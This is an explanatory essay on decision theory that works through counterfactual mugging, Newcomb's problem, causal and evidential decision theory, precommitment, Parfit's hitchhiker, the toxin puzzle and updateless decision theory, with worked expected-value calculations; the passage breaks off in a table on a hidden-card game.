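# Counterfactual mugging and how to act on a prophecy

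## What is counterfactual mugging?

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty. A being that predicts people's choices accurately tosses a coin. If the coin lands one way, the being asks you for a small sum of money. If it lands the other way, the being gives you a large sum, but only if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed the first way. You learn of this only after the coin has landed the first way and the being is asking you to pay. Vladimir Nesov posed the problem in 2009 on the forum LessWrong. It tests theories of rational choice because the plan that seems best before the toss requires you to pay after it, when paying seems to gain you nothing.

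Prophecies raise a related difficulty. Suppose someone with reliable foreknowledge tells you that you will die tomorrow. Your reaction can help determine whether the prophecy comes true, and a prophet who knows how you would react may take that into account when deciding whether to tell you. As with the coin, how you would respond to a message can affect what happens to you in situations where you never receive it.

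### Nesov's problem

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) calls the predictor Omega, the name Eliezer Yudkowsky had used for a similar being in an earlier forum post, *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*. Omega tells you that it tossed a fair coin, that the coin came up tails, and that it is therefore asking you for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay the $100 on tails. Whether you pay now will not change anything else.

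Several conditions rule out easy answers. Omega is completely honest, so its story about heads is not a trick to get your money. It can also work out what you would have done if asked, even when the coin lands heads and it doesn't ask. You learned of the arrangement only after the toss, so you could not have committed to paying beforehand. You will never meet Omega again, so you gain nothing from a reputation for paying.

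In a postscript, Nesov stipulates that the coin is deterministic and falls tails in practically every branch of reality. Otherwise, a reader who accepts the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible result of a quantum event occurs in some branch, might hope that paying enriches another version of himself in a branch where the coin fell heads. Under Nesov's condition, practically no version of the reader receives the $10,000, and the one-half chance of heads describes only his uncertainty before the toss.

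The benefit is "counterfactual" because it belongs to a course of events that did not happen. Nesov ended by asking his readers whether giving up $100 for such a benefit could count as winning.

### The sum before the toss and the sum after it

The usual way to compare risky options is by expected value. You multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. *Decision Theory FAQ* (2013) gives the example of a choice between a certain $1 million and an even chance of $3 million or nothing. The gamble has the higher expected value, $1.5 million, yet many people would take the certain million, because the first million matters more to them than the next two. Decision theorists allow for this by replacing money with utility, a number that measures how much an outcome is worth to the person choosing. The distinction matters little here, because an even chance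 of gaining $10,000 or losing $100 is worth having unless losing the $100 would hurt you more than gaining the $10,000 would help. The calculations below therefore use dollars.

What you compare before the toss is a pair of policies. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation you might make. Only one observation in this problem calls for an action, namely Omega's request, so there are just two policies to consider:

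| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The probabilities in this table are your prior, meaning the probabilities you hold before you take some observation into account. Once Omega asks for the money, you have something to take into account. Bayes' law gives the new probability of a hypothesis as its prior probability, times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. Omega always asks on tails and never on heads, so the overall probability of a request is 0.5, and

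P(tails | request) = (1 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 1.

That result is your posterior, and moving from the prior to the posterior is called updating. Under the posterior, paying has an expected value of 0 × $10,000 − 1 × $100 = −$100, and refusing has an expected value of $0.

Both calculations are correct and differ only in the probabilities they use. The choice between them is ordinarily easy because you act on what you know now. If you see that it is raining, you take an umbrella even if the forecast was good. Counterfactual mugging is harder because Omega's decision on heads depends on what you would do on tails. If you always act on the posterior, Omega can foresee that and won't give you the $10,000 even if the coin lands heads.

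### Newcomb's problem and the two standard theories

Counterfactual mugging descends from Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has already acted on a forecast of your choice. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem in 1960, and Nozick (1969) brought it into philosophy in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. In a version from Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, you see a transparent box holding £1,000 and a closed box. You can take the closed box alone or take both. Last night a demon scanned your brain. She put £1,000,000 in the closed box if she predicted that you would take only that one, and left it empty if she predicted that you would take both. Her predictions have almost always been right.

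Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that you should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes one way to make this precise. You draw a diagram of what causes what, cut the links between your act and its causes, set the act to the option you are considering, and trace the effects forward. In Newcomb's problem, your choice doesn't affect what is in the closed box, because the demon decided last night whether to put the million there. Let x be the probability you give to the million being there. Taking only the closed box is then worth £1,000,000x in expectation and taking both is worth £1,000,000x + £1,000, so taking both is better by £1,000 for every value of x.

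Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that you should choose the act that would be the best news to learn you had done. In place of a fixed x, its followers use the probability of each state of the world conditional on the act:

expected utility of A = Σ U(outcome of A in state S) × P(S | A), summed over the possible states S.

Schwarz supposes that you are 95 per cent confident in the demon's prediction. Taking one box is then worth 1,000,000 × 0.95 = £950,000. Taking both is worth 1,001,000 × 0.05 + 1,000 × 0.95 = £51,000. By this calculation, you should take only the closed box.

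Those who take one box argue that people who did so nearly always left with a million. Those who take both reply that the one-boxers were rich because of what the demon had put in front of them, and that each would have had £1,000 more by taking both. Schwarz adds an argument about a friend who has seen inside the closed box and wants you to do well. She will advise you to take both boxes whether the closed one is empty or full. Since you know what she would tell you, it seems that you should follow her advice without waiting to hear it. Nozick found that nearly everyone he asked was sure of the answer, but they divided almost evenly over what it was. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, describes the debate as ongoing, with several contemporary philosophers leaning towards the evidential side.

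### Why both theories refuse Omega

One might expect the same split over counterfactual mugging, with evidential decision theorists paying and causal ones refusing. In fact neither group pays.

The causal theorist's reasoning is almost the same. Paying cannot change how the coin landed, and its only relevant effect is that you have $100 less.

An evidential theorist also refuses to pay. Paying is excellent evidence that Omega would have predicted payment on heads, and so would have given you $10,000. But you already know that the coin fell tails, so the probability of heads conditional on your paying is still zero, and the expected utility of paying is 10,000 × 0 − 100 × 1 = −100. In Newcomb's problem, your choice is evidence about a box you are about to open, whereas here it is evidence about a gift you already know you will not get, so it adds nothing to the expected utility of paying.

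In Newcomb's problem, a one-boxer acts against the advice that Schwarz's well-informed friend would give after looking inside the opaque box. In counterfactual mugging, by contrast, nothing is hidden from you. You know how the coin fell, what would have happened had it fallen the other way, and that refusing to pay leaves you $100 better off. Anyone who pays must therefore hold that the best act can be one that leaves the agent worse off as things now stand, given everything the agent knows.

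Some decision theorists hold this. Updateless decision theory (UDT), for example, is the view that you should follow the policy that is best by the prior, whatever you have since observed, and its followers pay. Followers of CDT and EDT refuse because they update on how the coin landed. If they could have fixed a policy before the toss, and before Omega had made any prediction, they would have chosen to pay, because that policy has an expected value of $4,950.

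### How good must the predictor be?

The problem has the same structure when Omega is an imperfect predictor, although a perfect Omega makes it look unrealistic. Soares and Fallenstein call it a common misconception that puzzles like Newcomb's need a perfect predictor. In their example, the programmers of an artificial agent know its workings well enough to predict with 90 per cent accuracy whether it will cooperate with them.

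Let Omega be right with probability q, whichever kind of person it is predicting. If you are a payer, then on heads it correctly foresees this with probability q and gives you $10,000. If you are a refuser, it mistakes you for a payer with probability 1 − q and gives you the $10,000 anyway. Before the toss, the two policies are worth

pay: 0.5 × 10,000 × q − 0.5 × 100

refuse: 0.5 × 10,000 × (1 − q).

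Subtracting one from the other shows that paying is the better policy when 0.5 × 10,000 × (2q − 1) is greater than 50, which is true whenever q is greater than 0.505.

| Accuracy q | Pay if asked | Refuse if asked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $2,450 | $2,500 |
| 0.505 | $2,475 | $2,475 |
| 0.6 | $2,950 | $2,000 |
| 0.9 | $4,450 | $500 |
| 1 | $4,950 | $0 |

Omega needs to be only slightly more accurate than a coin flip for paying to be the better policy, because the prize is a hundred times the price. The accuracy must exceed one half plus the price divided by twice the prize. If Omega offered only $200 for the same $100, it would have to be right more than 75 per cent of the time. By the same calculation, an evidential theorist facing Newcomb's problem should take only the closed box if the demon's accuracy exceeds 0.5005.

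A single figure for accuracy can mislead. Suppose that nine people in ten are payers and that a predictor guesses "payer" every time. It is right about 90 per cent of people, but a refuser collects on heads just as a payer does, so nobody gains by paying. Whether paying is worthwhile depends on how much more likely Omega is to predict payment from a payer than from a refuser. At Nesov's stakes, that gap must be more than one percentage point. The gap is hard to measure in practice, because Omega never asks for payment on heads and nobody sees whether its forecast was correct.

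Omega's accuracy, q, does not change the calculation after the toss. Once you know the coin fell tails, paying costs $100 whether q is 0.51 or 1, so someone who refuses to pay a perfect Omega has the same reason to refuse an imperfect one.

The calculation before the toss also depends on the assumption that nobody rewards refusal. A reader of Nesov's post imagined a rival being called No-mega, who asks you for nothing and gives you $10,000 if you are a person who would have refused Omega. If you meet No-mega with probability p and Omega with probability 1 − p, then refusing is worth 10,000p in advance and paying is worth 4,950 × (1 − p). Paying is the better policy only while p is below about 0.33. (Another reader put the limit at 9/29, or 0.31, by mistakenly treating the payment as a tenth of the prize instead of a hundredth.) Others in the discussion objected that you can ignore No-mega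 because Omega is the one standing in front of you. That is reasonable, but it means updating on Omega's arrival. Anyone who does that but refuses to update on the coin landing tails needs to explain the difference.

### The beggar, the god and the hidden card

The philosopher Kenny Easwaran had described a case of this form in 2007, before Nesov did, as a reader pointed out under Nesov's post. Easwaran got the case from Josh von Korff, then a physics graduate student at Berkeley. Each day, a traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god on the road. If he meets a beggar, he may give him a penny or keep it. If he meets a god, the god gives him a gold coin if he would have given the penny had he met a beggar instead.

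Von Korff wanted a procedure that would take one box in Newcomb's problem without following EDT everywhere. He proposed planning all your future decisions to maximise expected utility as you see it now, and then keeping to the plan. For the traveller, the plan is to give. Suppose a gold coin is worth 1,000 pennies and he meets a god one day in a hundred. Over a hundred days, a generous traveller can expect to give away 99 pennies and receive 1,000. Yet when he meets a beggar, he knows there is no god on the road that day and giving a penny will gain him nothing. Easwaran thought it very odd to give in those circumstances, though he accepted that giving seemed to be the best overall plan.

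Von Korff answered the feeling of oddness by arguing that if people could get food in no other way, everyone would see the generous doing well, and generosity would spread quickly. This reply relies on the meetings happening daily. A traveller who gives today can expect gold on some later day, and if his giving today keeps up the habit that the gods reward, even a causal decision theorist could find a reason to give. Nesov's version offers no such reason, since the offer comes once and the coin has already landed.

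Both stories rely on a benefactor with peculiar tastes, which can make the problem feel rigged. Demski and Garrabrant describe a card game that has no benefactor, and they regard it as equivalent to counterfactual mugging (*Embedded Agency*, 2019). Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars, while Bob's losses follow a rule that makes honesty his best strategy. He is in another room and cannot see her face, but he is good at working out how she thinks.

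Alice draws a low card. If she shows it, Bob states a probability of zero and she loses nothing. If she hides it, the best she can hope for is that Bob says one half, which costs her 25 cents. But if Alice is someone who shows low cards, hiding a high card gives it away, and she loses a full dollar. Showing low cards therefore costs her an average of 50 cents a game, while always hiding costs her 25. The 25 cents she gives up by hiding a low card corresponds to the $100, and the 75 cents she would have saved with a high card corresponds to Omega's prize. People make the same kind of trade-off when they decline to answer a question despite having nothing to hide, so that declining when they do have something to hide would reveal nothing.

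### From the coin to the prophecy

In all these cases the predictor does not tell you its forecast. Demski and Garrabrant also consider a predictor that does. If you always do the opposite of what you hear, an accurate predictor cannot tell you its forecast, because whatever it announced would be wrong. But if there is some forecast that you would fulfil on hearing it, the predictor can steer you by announcing that one. Since you decide how you react to each forecast, you have some control over which ones it can truthfully give you.

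With a prophecy, as in Omega's game, your policy matters beyond the moment at which you act on it. But in Omega's game your policy has no influence on the coin. Omega asks you for money half the time whether or not you would pay, and your policy determines only what you receive on heads. With a prophecy, your policy may affect whether you hear it at all and whether the event it describes takes place. Two questions therefore need separate answers. The first is whether, after the toss, you should follow the policy that looked best before it. The second is whether hearing a prophecy is the same kind of case, so that what is right for someone facing Omega is also right for someone who has just learned that he will die tomorrow.

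## What does precommitment change?

A precommitment is a step taken in advance that guarantees a later choice or penalizes departing from it. In Nesov's example from *Counterfactual Mugging*, you hear about Omega's arrangement before the coin toss and sign a contract with a third party. Under the contract, you lose $1,000 if you refuse Omega's request for the $100. If the coin then lands tails, refusing costs you $1,000 and paying costs only $100, so you will pay.

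| What you do | Heads | Tails | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign, then pay if asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Sign, then refuse if asked | $0 | −$1,000 | −$500 |
| Don't sign, and refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Followers of CDT and EDT would both refuse to pay Omega without a contract, but both would sign this one before the toss if Omega had not yet made its prediction. The causal theorist would sign because signing causes Omega to predict payment, and the evidential theorist would sign because signing is strong evidence that Omega will predict payment. Each would pay up to $4,950 for the contract. If the coin lands tails, they pay Omega to avoid losing $1,000, not because they have come to believe they should pay for the sake of a prize they can no longer win.

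The penalty has to exceed $100. If it were $50, you would still refuse on tails, and Omega would know it. You also need a third party who won't bargain. If the coin lands tails, the third party gets nothing if you pay Omega, so it would gain by accepting $50 to tear up the contract, and you would save $50. If Omega can foresee that deal, it won't pay you on heads, even though you signed.

### Penalties, binding and resolve

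A penalty leaves the choice with you. If you turned out to need the $100 badly enough, you could keep it and lose $1,000. Binding yourself removes that later choice. For example, you could leave $100 with a bank before the toss, with irrevocable instructions to give it to Omega on request.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, argue that even a perfectly rational person can need this ability. In their example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, finishing within an hour. Eve likes apple, but God will expel her from the Garden of Eden if she takes infinitely many pieces, and she would rather stay than have any amount of apple. Suppose she is sure that her choice about one piece will not influence her choices about the others. Then she does better to take each piece than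 to refuse it, because one more piece cannot turn a finite number into an infinite one. So she takes them all and is expelled.

If Eve could bind herself at the start to taking the first million pieces and no others, she would have plenty of apple and stay where she is. Planning to stop at a million doesn't help, because when the next piece arrives she can reconsider, and she has the same reason to take it as she had to take the others. In the most familiar cases of binding, people expect their values to change, as Ulysses did when he bound himself to resist the Sirens, but Eve's values never change, and neither do yours when Omega's coin lands.

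Arntzenius and his co-authors conclude that Eve is not irrational and that her trouble comes from being unable to bind herself. A later paper, *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, makes that conclusion harder to accept. It compares her situation to having intransitive preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, which philosophers usually consider clearly irrational. Like someone with such preferences, Eve can be exploited through a series of trades, although nothing is obviously wrong with what she wants.

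You might instead make a plan and keep to it by resolve, while remaining free to break it without penalty. Edward McClennen defended this idea, which he called "resolute choice", in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute person who had planned before the toss to pay Omega would pay on tails because that was her plan. Ferrero (2010) describes decisions about the future in a similar way in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*. On his account, you are still in rational control when the time comes, and your earlier decision has authority over what you do without setting off a mechanism that forces you to act.

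Meacham (2010) points out in *Binding and Its Consequences* that resolve doesn't help someone who always follows CDT or EDT. Binding gives an agent extra options, whereas resolve only gives her the strength to carry out a plan. Suppose a causal decision theorist plans to pay Omega if the coin lands tails. When it does, her theory favours refusing. If she refuses, the plan has achieved nothing, and if she pays, she has stopped following her theory. A penalty for refusing avoids this problem because it makes paying the better act by her own standards. To be resolute, she would have to accept that having made a plan can be a reason for carrying it out, even when everything else favours dropping it.

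### Parfit's hitchhiker

A case in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) tests resolve. Your car breaks down at midnight in a desert. The only other driver stops, and you offer him a large reward to take you home. You have no money with you, so you would have to pay him when you arrive. But you can't lie convincingly, because a blush or your tone of voice always gives you away. You also know that you never act against your own interests, and once you are home, paying him will be against them. You therefore can't convince him that you will pay, and he drives off.

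Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, attach numbers to the story. The driver wants $1,000 from a cash machine in town, he detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy, and dying in the desert is as bad for you as losing $1,000,000. If he is equally accurate about people who will pay and people who won't, your prospects in the desert are

if you will pay in town: 0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −$10,990

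if you will refuse in town: 0.99 × (−1,000,000) + 0.01 × 0 = −$990,000.

Once you are in town, however, you would save $1,000 by refusing to pay. A causal theorist and an evidential theorist would both refuse, as they refuse Omega, because they know the rescue has already happened. The driver predicts this and leaves them both in the desert. While still there, either would gladly sign a contract that fined them $2,000 for not paying.

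Resolve would work as well as the contract for anyone who had it. The driver wants to know whether you will pay in town, and he doesn't mind if you do it from fear of a fine or because you said you would. But your resolve has to last until you pay, because he can tell in the desert if it is going to fail at the cash machine.

This doesn't settle whether paying is rational. Adams (1989) reports Parfit's view that people are often worse off if they are disposed never to deny themselves anything. A theory that tells each of us to pursue our own interests is in this sense indirectly self-defeating, but Parfit denied that it fails in its own terms. Its defenders can agree that you would be better off as someone who pays and still say that paying is against your interests when you do it.

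Many people who would refuse Omega feel that they ought to pay the driver. One likely reason is that he has saved your life, and refusing would betray him. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that such moral overtones affect people's judgements. They compare the story with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts in the million only if she expects you to leave the $1,000 behind when you see both boxes full. They regard the two problems as equivalent, yet the most common view of the transparent-box problem is that you should take both boxes. Paying Omega is harder to accept than leaving the $1,000 or paying the driver, since on tails you have received nothing and never will. The hitchhiker also has time to commit himself, because he hears the terms before the driver decides.

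### The toxin puzzle

In Parfit's case, you have to pay in order to be someone the driver will rescue. Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, describes a reward for intending to do something unpleasant, whether or not you do it. A billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do you no lasting harm. He will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check whether you have the intention. You are free to change your mind once you have the money.

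You would happily be ill for a day in return for a million dollars. But by tomorrow afternoon it will already be settled whether you get the money, and drinking the toxin will only make you ill. If you can see tonight that you will have no reason to drink it, you probably can't intend to. You also can't plan to form the intention tonight and drop it in the morning, because someone with that plan doesn't intend to drink.

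An outside penalty for not drinking the toxin would solve the problem. You could promise someone who would never release you that you'll drink it, or arrange that if you don't, everything you own goes to your least favourite political party or a hitman kills you. The billionaire's terms forbid such arrangements, as well as hiring a hypnotist or making yourself forget the facts. Kavka concludes that you can't intend whatever you like, just as you can't believe whatever you like. In his view, an intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for acting. The million dollars gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it.

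If he is right, resolving to do something cannot always replace binding yourself to do it. A defender of resolute choice could reply that having made the plan is itself a reason to drink. Kavka comes close to this when he grants that promising yourself to drink might work if you were unusual enough to pride yourself on keeping every such promise. Such a person could intend to drink the toxin, collect the money and spend a day in bed. Most of us would excuse ourselves from the promise, and because we know this, we can't form the intention.

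Parfit's driver predicts whether you will pay, whereas the scanner detects what you intend at midnight. If the driver predicts that you will pay and you then refuse, he was wrong, which rarely happens. If the scanner detects your intention and you unexpectedly lose your nerve the next day, the scanner was still right and you keep the million. Omega is like the driver. It predicts whether you would pay if it asked, so you gain nothing on heads from a sincere intention that you would not have carried out on tails.

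### When you make the commitment

A commitment can affect a prediction only if it comes before the prediction. In Newcomb's problem, a causal theorist would bind herself to taking one box if she could do so before the demon scanned her brain, because that would cause the demon to put the million in the box. Once the scan is over, she has no reason to bind herself, and she takes both boxes. Meacham considers a predictor who predicts your choice before you are born. A causal theorist can never influence that prediction, so she ends up with $1,000 even if she has been able to bind herself all her life.

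CDT therefore recommends preparing to take one box for predictions that haven't been made yet, but taking both boxes for predictions that have. Yudkowsky and Soares think a theory that advises you to stop using it in future cases is a poor candidate for the correct theory of rational choice. They report that some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept this inconsistency over time as rational.

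With Omega, it matters when Omega makes its forecast and when you learn how the coin fell. Suppose Omega scanned you last week and recorded its forecast but hasn't yet tossed the coin, and someone now offers you Nesov's contract. Let x be your probability that Omega predicted you would pay. A causal theorist values signing at $(5,000x − 50) and not signing at $5,000x, so she doesn't sign. An evidential theorist treats signing as evidence that Omega predicted she would pay. If Omega is perfectly accurate, she values signing at $4,950 and not signing at $0, so she signs.

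| When you can sign | Causal theorist | Evidential theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Before the forecast, not knowing how the coin fell or will fall | Signs | Signs |
| After the forecast, not knowing how the coin fell or will fall | Doesn't sign | Signs |
| After learning that the coin fell tails | Doesn't sign | Doesn't sign |

The toss itself makes no difference to the evidential theorist. She would still sign after the coin had landed, and would refuse only once she saw the result.

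### Binding yourself before you know the problem

Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, accepts for the sake of argument that ideally rational people would bind themselves to taking one box if they knew about the problem before the prediction. They would then take one box, but in his view they would not decide to, because binding turns their future selves into automatons that carry out the plan. A rational person might therefore end up taking one box even though nobody can rationally decide to. By the same reasoning, paying Omega isn't necessarily a rational choice for someone who is still free to refuse, even though people would bind themselves to paying.

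In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, nobody warns you in advance. You could still bind yourself by becoming someone who takes one box in any such problem you might face. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn has endorsed this idea. Schwarz objects that such a disposition can also leave you worse off, as in a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. You again face a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. This time, the demon has tried to predict what you would do in the original Newcomb's problem. She has put $1 million in the opaque box if you would take both boxes there, and nothing if you would take one.

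Everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, including people who are committed to taking one in the original. If the demon is right about them, those people get $1,000 and committed two-boxers get $1,001,000. Suppose that you are going to face one of the two problems, and that r is the probability that it will be the original. With perfect predictors, the two dispositions are worth

one-boxing in the original: 1,000,000r + 1,000(1 − r)

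two-boxing in the original: 1,000r + 1,001,000(1 − r).

Committing in advance to taking one box is worthwhile only if r is greater than about 0.5003. Schwarz sees no reason to think Newcomb's Problem is more or less likely than Newcomb's Revenge, and he doesn't think Newcomb's Revenge is any less fair.

One of Schwarz's readers replied that the two are not equally common. People constantly judge one another's characters before deciding whom to trust, and those they trust do well, while hardly anyone rewards people for being untrustworthy. That seems right about human life. Schwarz answered that most people also care about integrity, reputation and one another's welfare, so the situations in which they cooperate may not have the structure of Newcomb's problem. If you keep your word because you value keeping it, CDT can explain your behaviour without assuming that you bound yourself in advance.

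### Acting as you would have bound yourself to act

Meacham objects to how Arntzenius and his colleagues defend standard decision theory. They hold that a theory isn't at fault if it leads people to disaster only because they can't bind themselves. Meacham replies that this just means Eve would have been all right in a different situation. Knowing everything would also help her, but we don't excuse a theory's bad advice just because its followers aren't omniscient. The excuse would work if every possible rule led to the same disaster, so he proposes a rule that avoids it, which he calls cohesive decision theory.

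The rule ranks what he calls comprehensive strategies. A comprehensive strategy assigns an available act to every decision problem you could face, where a decision problem consists of your current probabilities, your current utilities and your options. You evaluate each strategy by the probabilities and utilities you started with:

cohesive expected utility of strategy S = Σ U₀(w) × P₀(w, given that you follow S), summed over possible worlds w.

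You then do whatever the best strategy prescribes for your current problem. The rule has an evidential and a causal version, depending on how you interpret "given that you follow S". If your initial probabilities treat the coin as fair, paying Omega is the better strategy in the evidential version, by the same calculation that favoured it before the toss. On this version, you should therefore pay on tails even though you never signed or planned anything. The causal version gives the same answer if following the strategy would influence Omega's forecast, but not if Omega made the forecast before you were born.

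A natural objection is that people should act on their current probabilities, not the ones they started with. Meacham replies that a strategy does take account of what you have learned, because it can prescribe different acts for different states of knowledge. He also argues that the objection assumes its conclusion if it defines acting reasonably as maximising expected utility by your current probabilities. This is a fair criticism of the argument, but it won't satisfy someone who has seen the coin and wants to know why an earlier, less informed assessment should decide what they do.

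Meacham admits that his rule has other awkward results. An alcoholic likes the atmosphere of her local bar but believes that she would start drinking if she went there. Going and not drinking is a better strategy than staying at home, so according to the rule she should go. Choosing what you would have bound yourself to do assumes that you will follow through, which may be a dangerous assumption for someone who can't bind herself.

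### What commitments require

Yudkowsky and Soares criticize relying on real commitments because they use up resources and you have to see the need for them in time. If you are certain to be part of Omega's game, Nesov's contract is worth $4,950 to you. If you think the chance is one in a million, it is worth about half a cent, which is less than it would cost to write. You would also need a separate contract for every other predictor you might meet. A general commitment to do what predictors reward would avoid this, but you would have to know which predictors you were likely to meet, as Newcomb's Revenge shows.

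Resolving to follow a plan takes fewer resources than making a contract, but both require foresight. According to Meacham, proposals like McClennen's apply to people who have already made a plan or committed themselves, whereas his own rule requires no earlier plan.

In Nesov's problem, you first hear of the arrangement after the coin has landed tails, when Omega asks for your money. Signing a contract at that point would only add a penalty for refusing, and binding yourself to pay would amount to paying. You also have no earlier plan to stick to. Your reason for paying must therefore be a commitment you would have made if you had had the chance.

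## How does an agent choose a whole policy, and from which state of knowledge?

Updateless decision theory (UDT) offers a general method for acting on commitments you would have made beforehand. You can apply it after the coin has landed, even if you didn't foresee the situation. To use it, you need to decide which probabilities count as your prior, and the theory's supporters disagree about that.

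### Wei Dai's procedure

Wei Dai, a contributor to LessWrong, set out the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai asks you to imagine that you are a decision algorithm with access to your own source code. Your input contains all your memories and everything you have sensed, and you must return an output. The world is a larger program that runs you, perhaps in several places. Your choice of output changes how that program runs wherever it gives you that input, and wherever it contains something logically equivalent to you, such as a predictor's accurate model of you. You estimate how the world would go for each possible output and return the one with the highest expected utility.

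Dai wrote counterfactual mugging as a short program of this kind. The agent starts with $100. If the coin lands tails (naming the sides as Nesov does), the agent is asked for the money, and the program deducts $100 if the agent agrees. If the coin lands heads, the program runs Omega's prediction of what the agent would answer on tails, and adds $10,000 if the predicted answer is yes. The same answer therefore affects both cases. Agreeing leaves the agent with nothing on tails and $10,100 on heads, which averages $5,050. Refusing leaves it with $100 either way. Agreeing is better by $4,950 on average, as it was in the calculation before the toss.

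The agent never sets the probability of heads to zero. In Dai's scheme, an agent can ignore a possible world only if nothing in it depends on the output the agent is choosing, and what Omega does if the coin lands heads depends on what the agent would answer if it landed tails.

This first version of UDT chooses an output only for the input you have received, which can go wrong when your outputs for different inputs have to fit together. Suppose someone copies you, puts one copy in a red room and the other in a green room, and gives each copy $10 if one presses button A and the other presses button B. In either room, you can't tell which button is better without knowing which one you press in the other. If both copies press A, they get nothing. But if each copy instead chooses a complete rule, such as "A in the red room and B in the green room", both can arrive at the same rule, and each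 can then follow the part for its own room. The reverse rule is just as good, so the copies also need to break that tie in the same way.

In February 2010, Dai changed the procedure so that the algorithm chooses among complete rules. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote out both versions formally under Dai's names for them, UDT1 and UDT1.1. The later version has four steps:

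1. List every observation you might make.
2. List every policy you could follow.
3. Work out the expected utility of each policy by your prior.
4. Do what the best policy assigns to the observation you have made.

You don't use your actual observation until the fourth step. As McAllister notes, an agent that remembers the best policy never needs to repeat the calculation. But the first calculation can be enormous. With two available acts, ten possible observations give 1,024 policies, and 300 observations give more policies than there are atoms in the observable universe. For simplicity, Dai described a search through every option, but expected a real agent to use something cleverer.

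### The value of a policy

The third step uses this formula:

V(π) = Σ over states s of P(s) × Σ over messages m of P(m | s, π) × U(s, m, π).

Here π is a policy. A state s is a way things might be that your policy cannot influence, such as how the coin falls, and P(s) is its prior probability. A message m is anything you might observe, including Omega's request or the absence of one. P(m | s, π) is the probability that you would observe m in state s if you followed π, and U(s, m, π) is the utility you would then receive. McAllister's formula combines P(s) and P(m | s, π) into a single factor, the probability that the world would run in a particular way if you followed the policy.

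Omega always asks on tails and never on heads, so the middle factor is 1 for the message you would get and 0 for the other. Writing the heads term first, the two policies are worth

V(pay) = 0.5 × 1 × 10,000 + 0.5 × 1 × (−100) = 4,950

V(refuse) = 0.5 × 1 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 × 0 = 0.

The policies differ only in the last factor. U depends on all of π, not just on what π has you do after the message you receive. For example, if the coin lands heads, you get no request and do nothing, but you receive $10,000 if your policy would have had you pay on tails.

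The middle factor matters when your policy affects what you see. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time about whether you would leave the $1,000 if you saw both boxes full. If your policy is to leave the $1,000 only when both boxes are full, you have a 0.99 chance of seeing the million, and your expected payoff is 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010. If your policy is always to take everything, you have a 0.01 chance of seeing the million, and your expected payoff is 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000.

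### When updating gives the same answer

In most decisions, your policy affects neither what you observe nor what you would receive in cases you don't encounter. The middle factor is then just P(m | s), and the utility depends only on the state and on π(m), the act your policy assigns to the message you received. By Bayes' law, P(s) × P(m | s) equals P(m) × P(s | m), so you can rearrange the formula as

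V(π) = Σ over m of P(m) × Σ over s of P(s | m) × U(s, π(m)).

Each message now has its own term, and changing what you do after one message doesn't change the other terms. You therefore get the best policy by choosing, for each message, the act with the highest expected utility under the posterior. An agent who updates would choose the same acts.

Dai illustrates the agreement with an urn containing five red balls and five white ones. An agent watches someone draw the balls one at a time without putting them back, and before each draw it states the probability that the next ball will be red. If it gave probability p to the colour that comes up, it scores log₂ p, which is 0 if it was certain and right, and −1 if it said one half. The best policy is to state the number of red balls left divided by the total number left. The agent starts at 5/10, then says 4/9 if the first ball was red and 5/9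 if it was white. This policy scores −log₂ 252 in total, about −7.98, whatever the order of the balls. Ignoring the earlier draws and saying one half every time scores −10. An updateless agent does learn from what it sees, because under the policy it chose beforehand, its answers depend on what it has seen.

The rearrangement fails for counterfactual mugging because the payoff on heads depends on what you would do on tails, and for the transparent boxes because the chance of seeing the million depends on what you would do on seeing it. Soares and Fallenstein observe that updating is usually the best policy, and that the policy-chooser does better, judged by the prior, whenever the two methods disagree. A policy-chooser can always choose to behave like an updater, but the reverse isn't always possible. Those who refuse Omega reject the prior as the standard.

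### Alice's hidden card

The rearrangement also fails in the card game from *Embedded Agency*, where Alice loses p² dollars if Bob gives a probability p that her card is high. She might see a high card or a low one, and she can show or hide either, so she has four policies. If Bob knows how she thinks, they cost her the following amounts:

| Alice's policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average loss |
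|---|---|---|---|
| Show either card | $0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| Show low, hide high | $0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| Hide low, show high | $0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| Hide either card | 25¢ | 25¢ | 25¢ |

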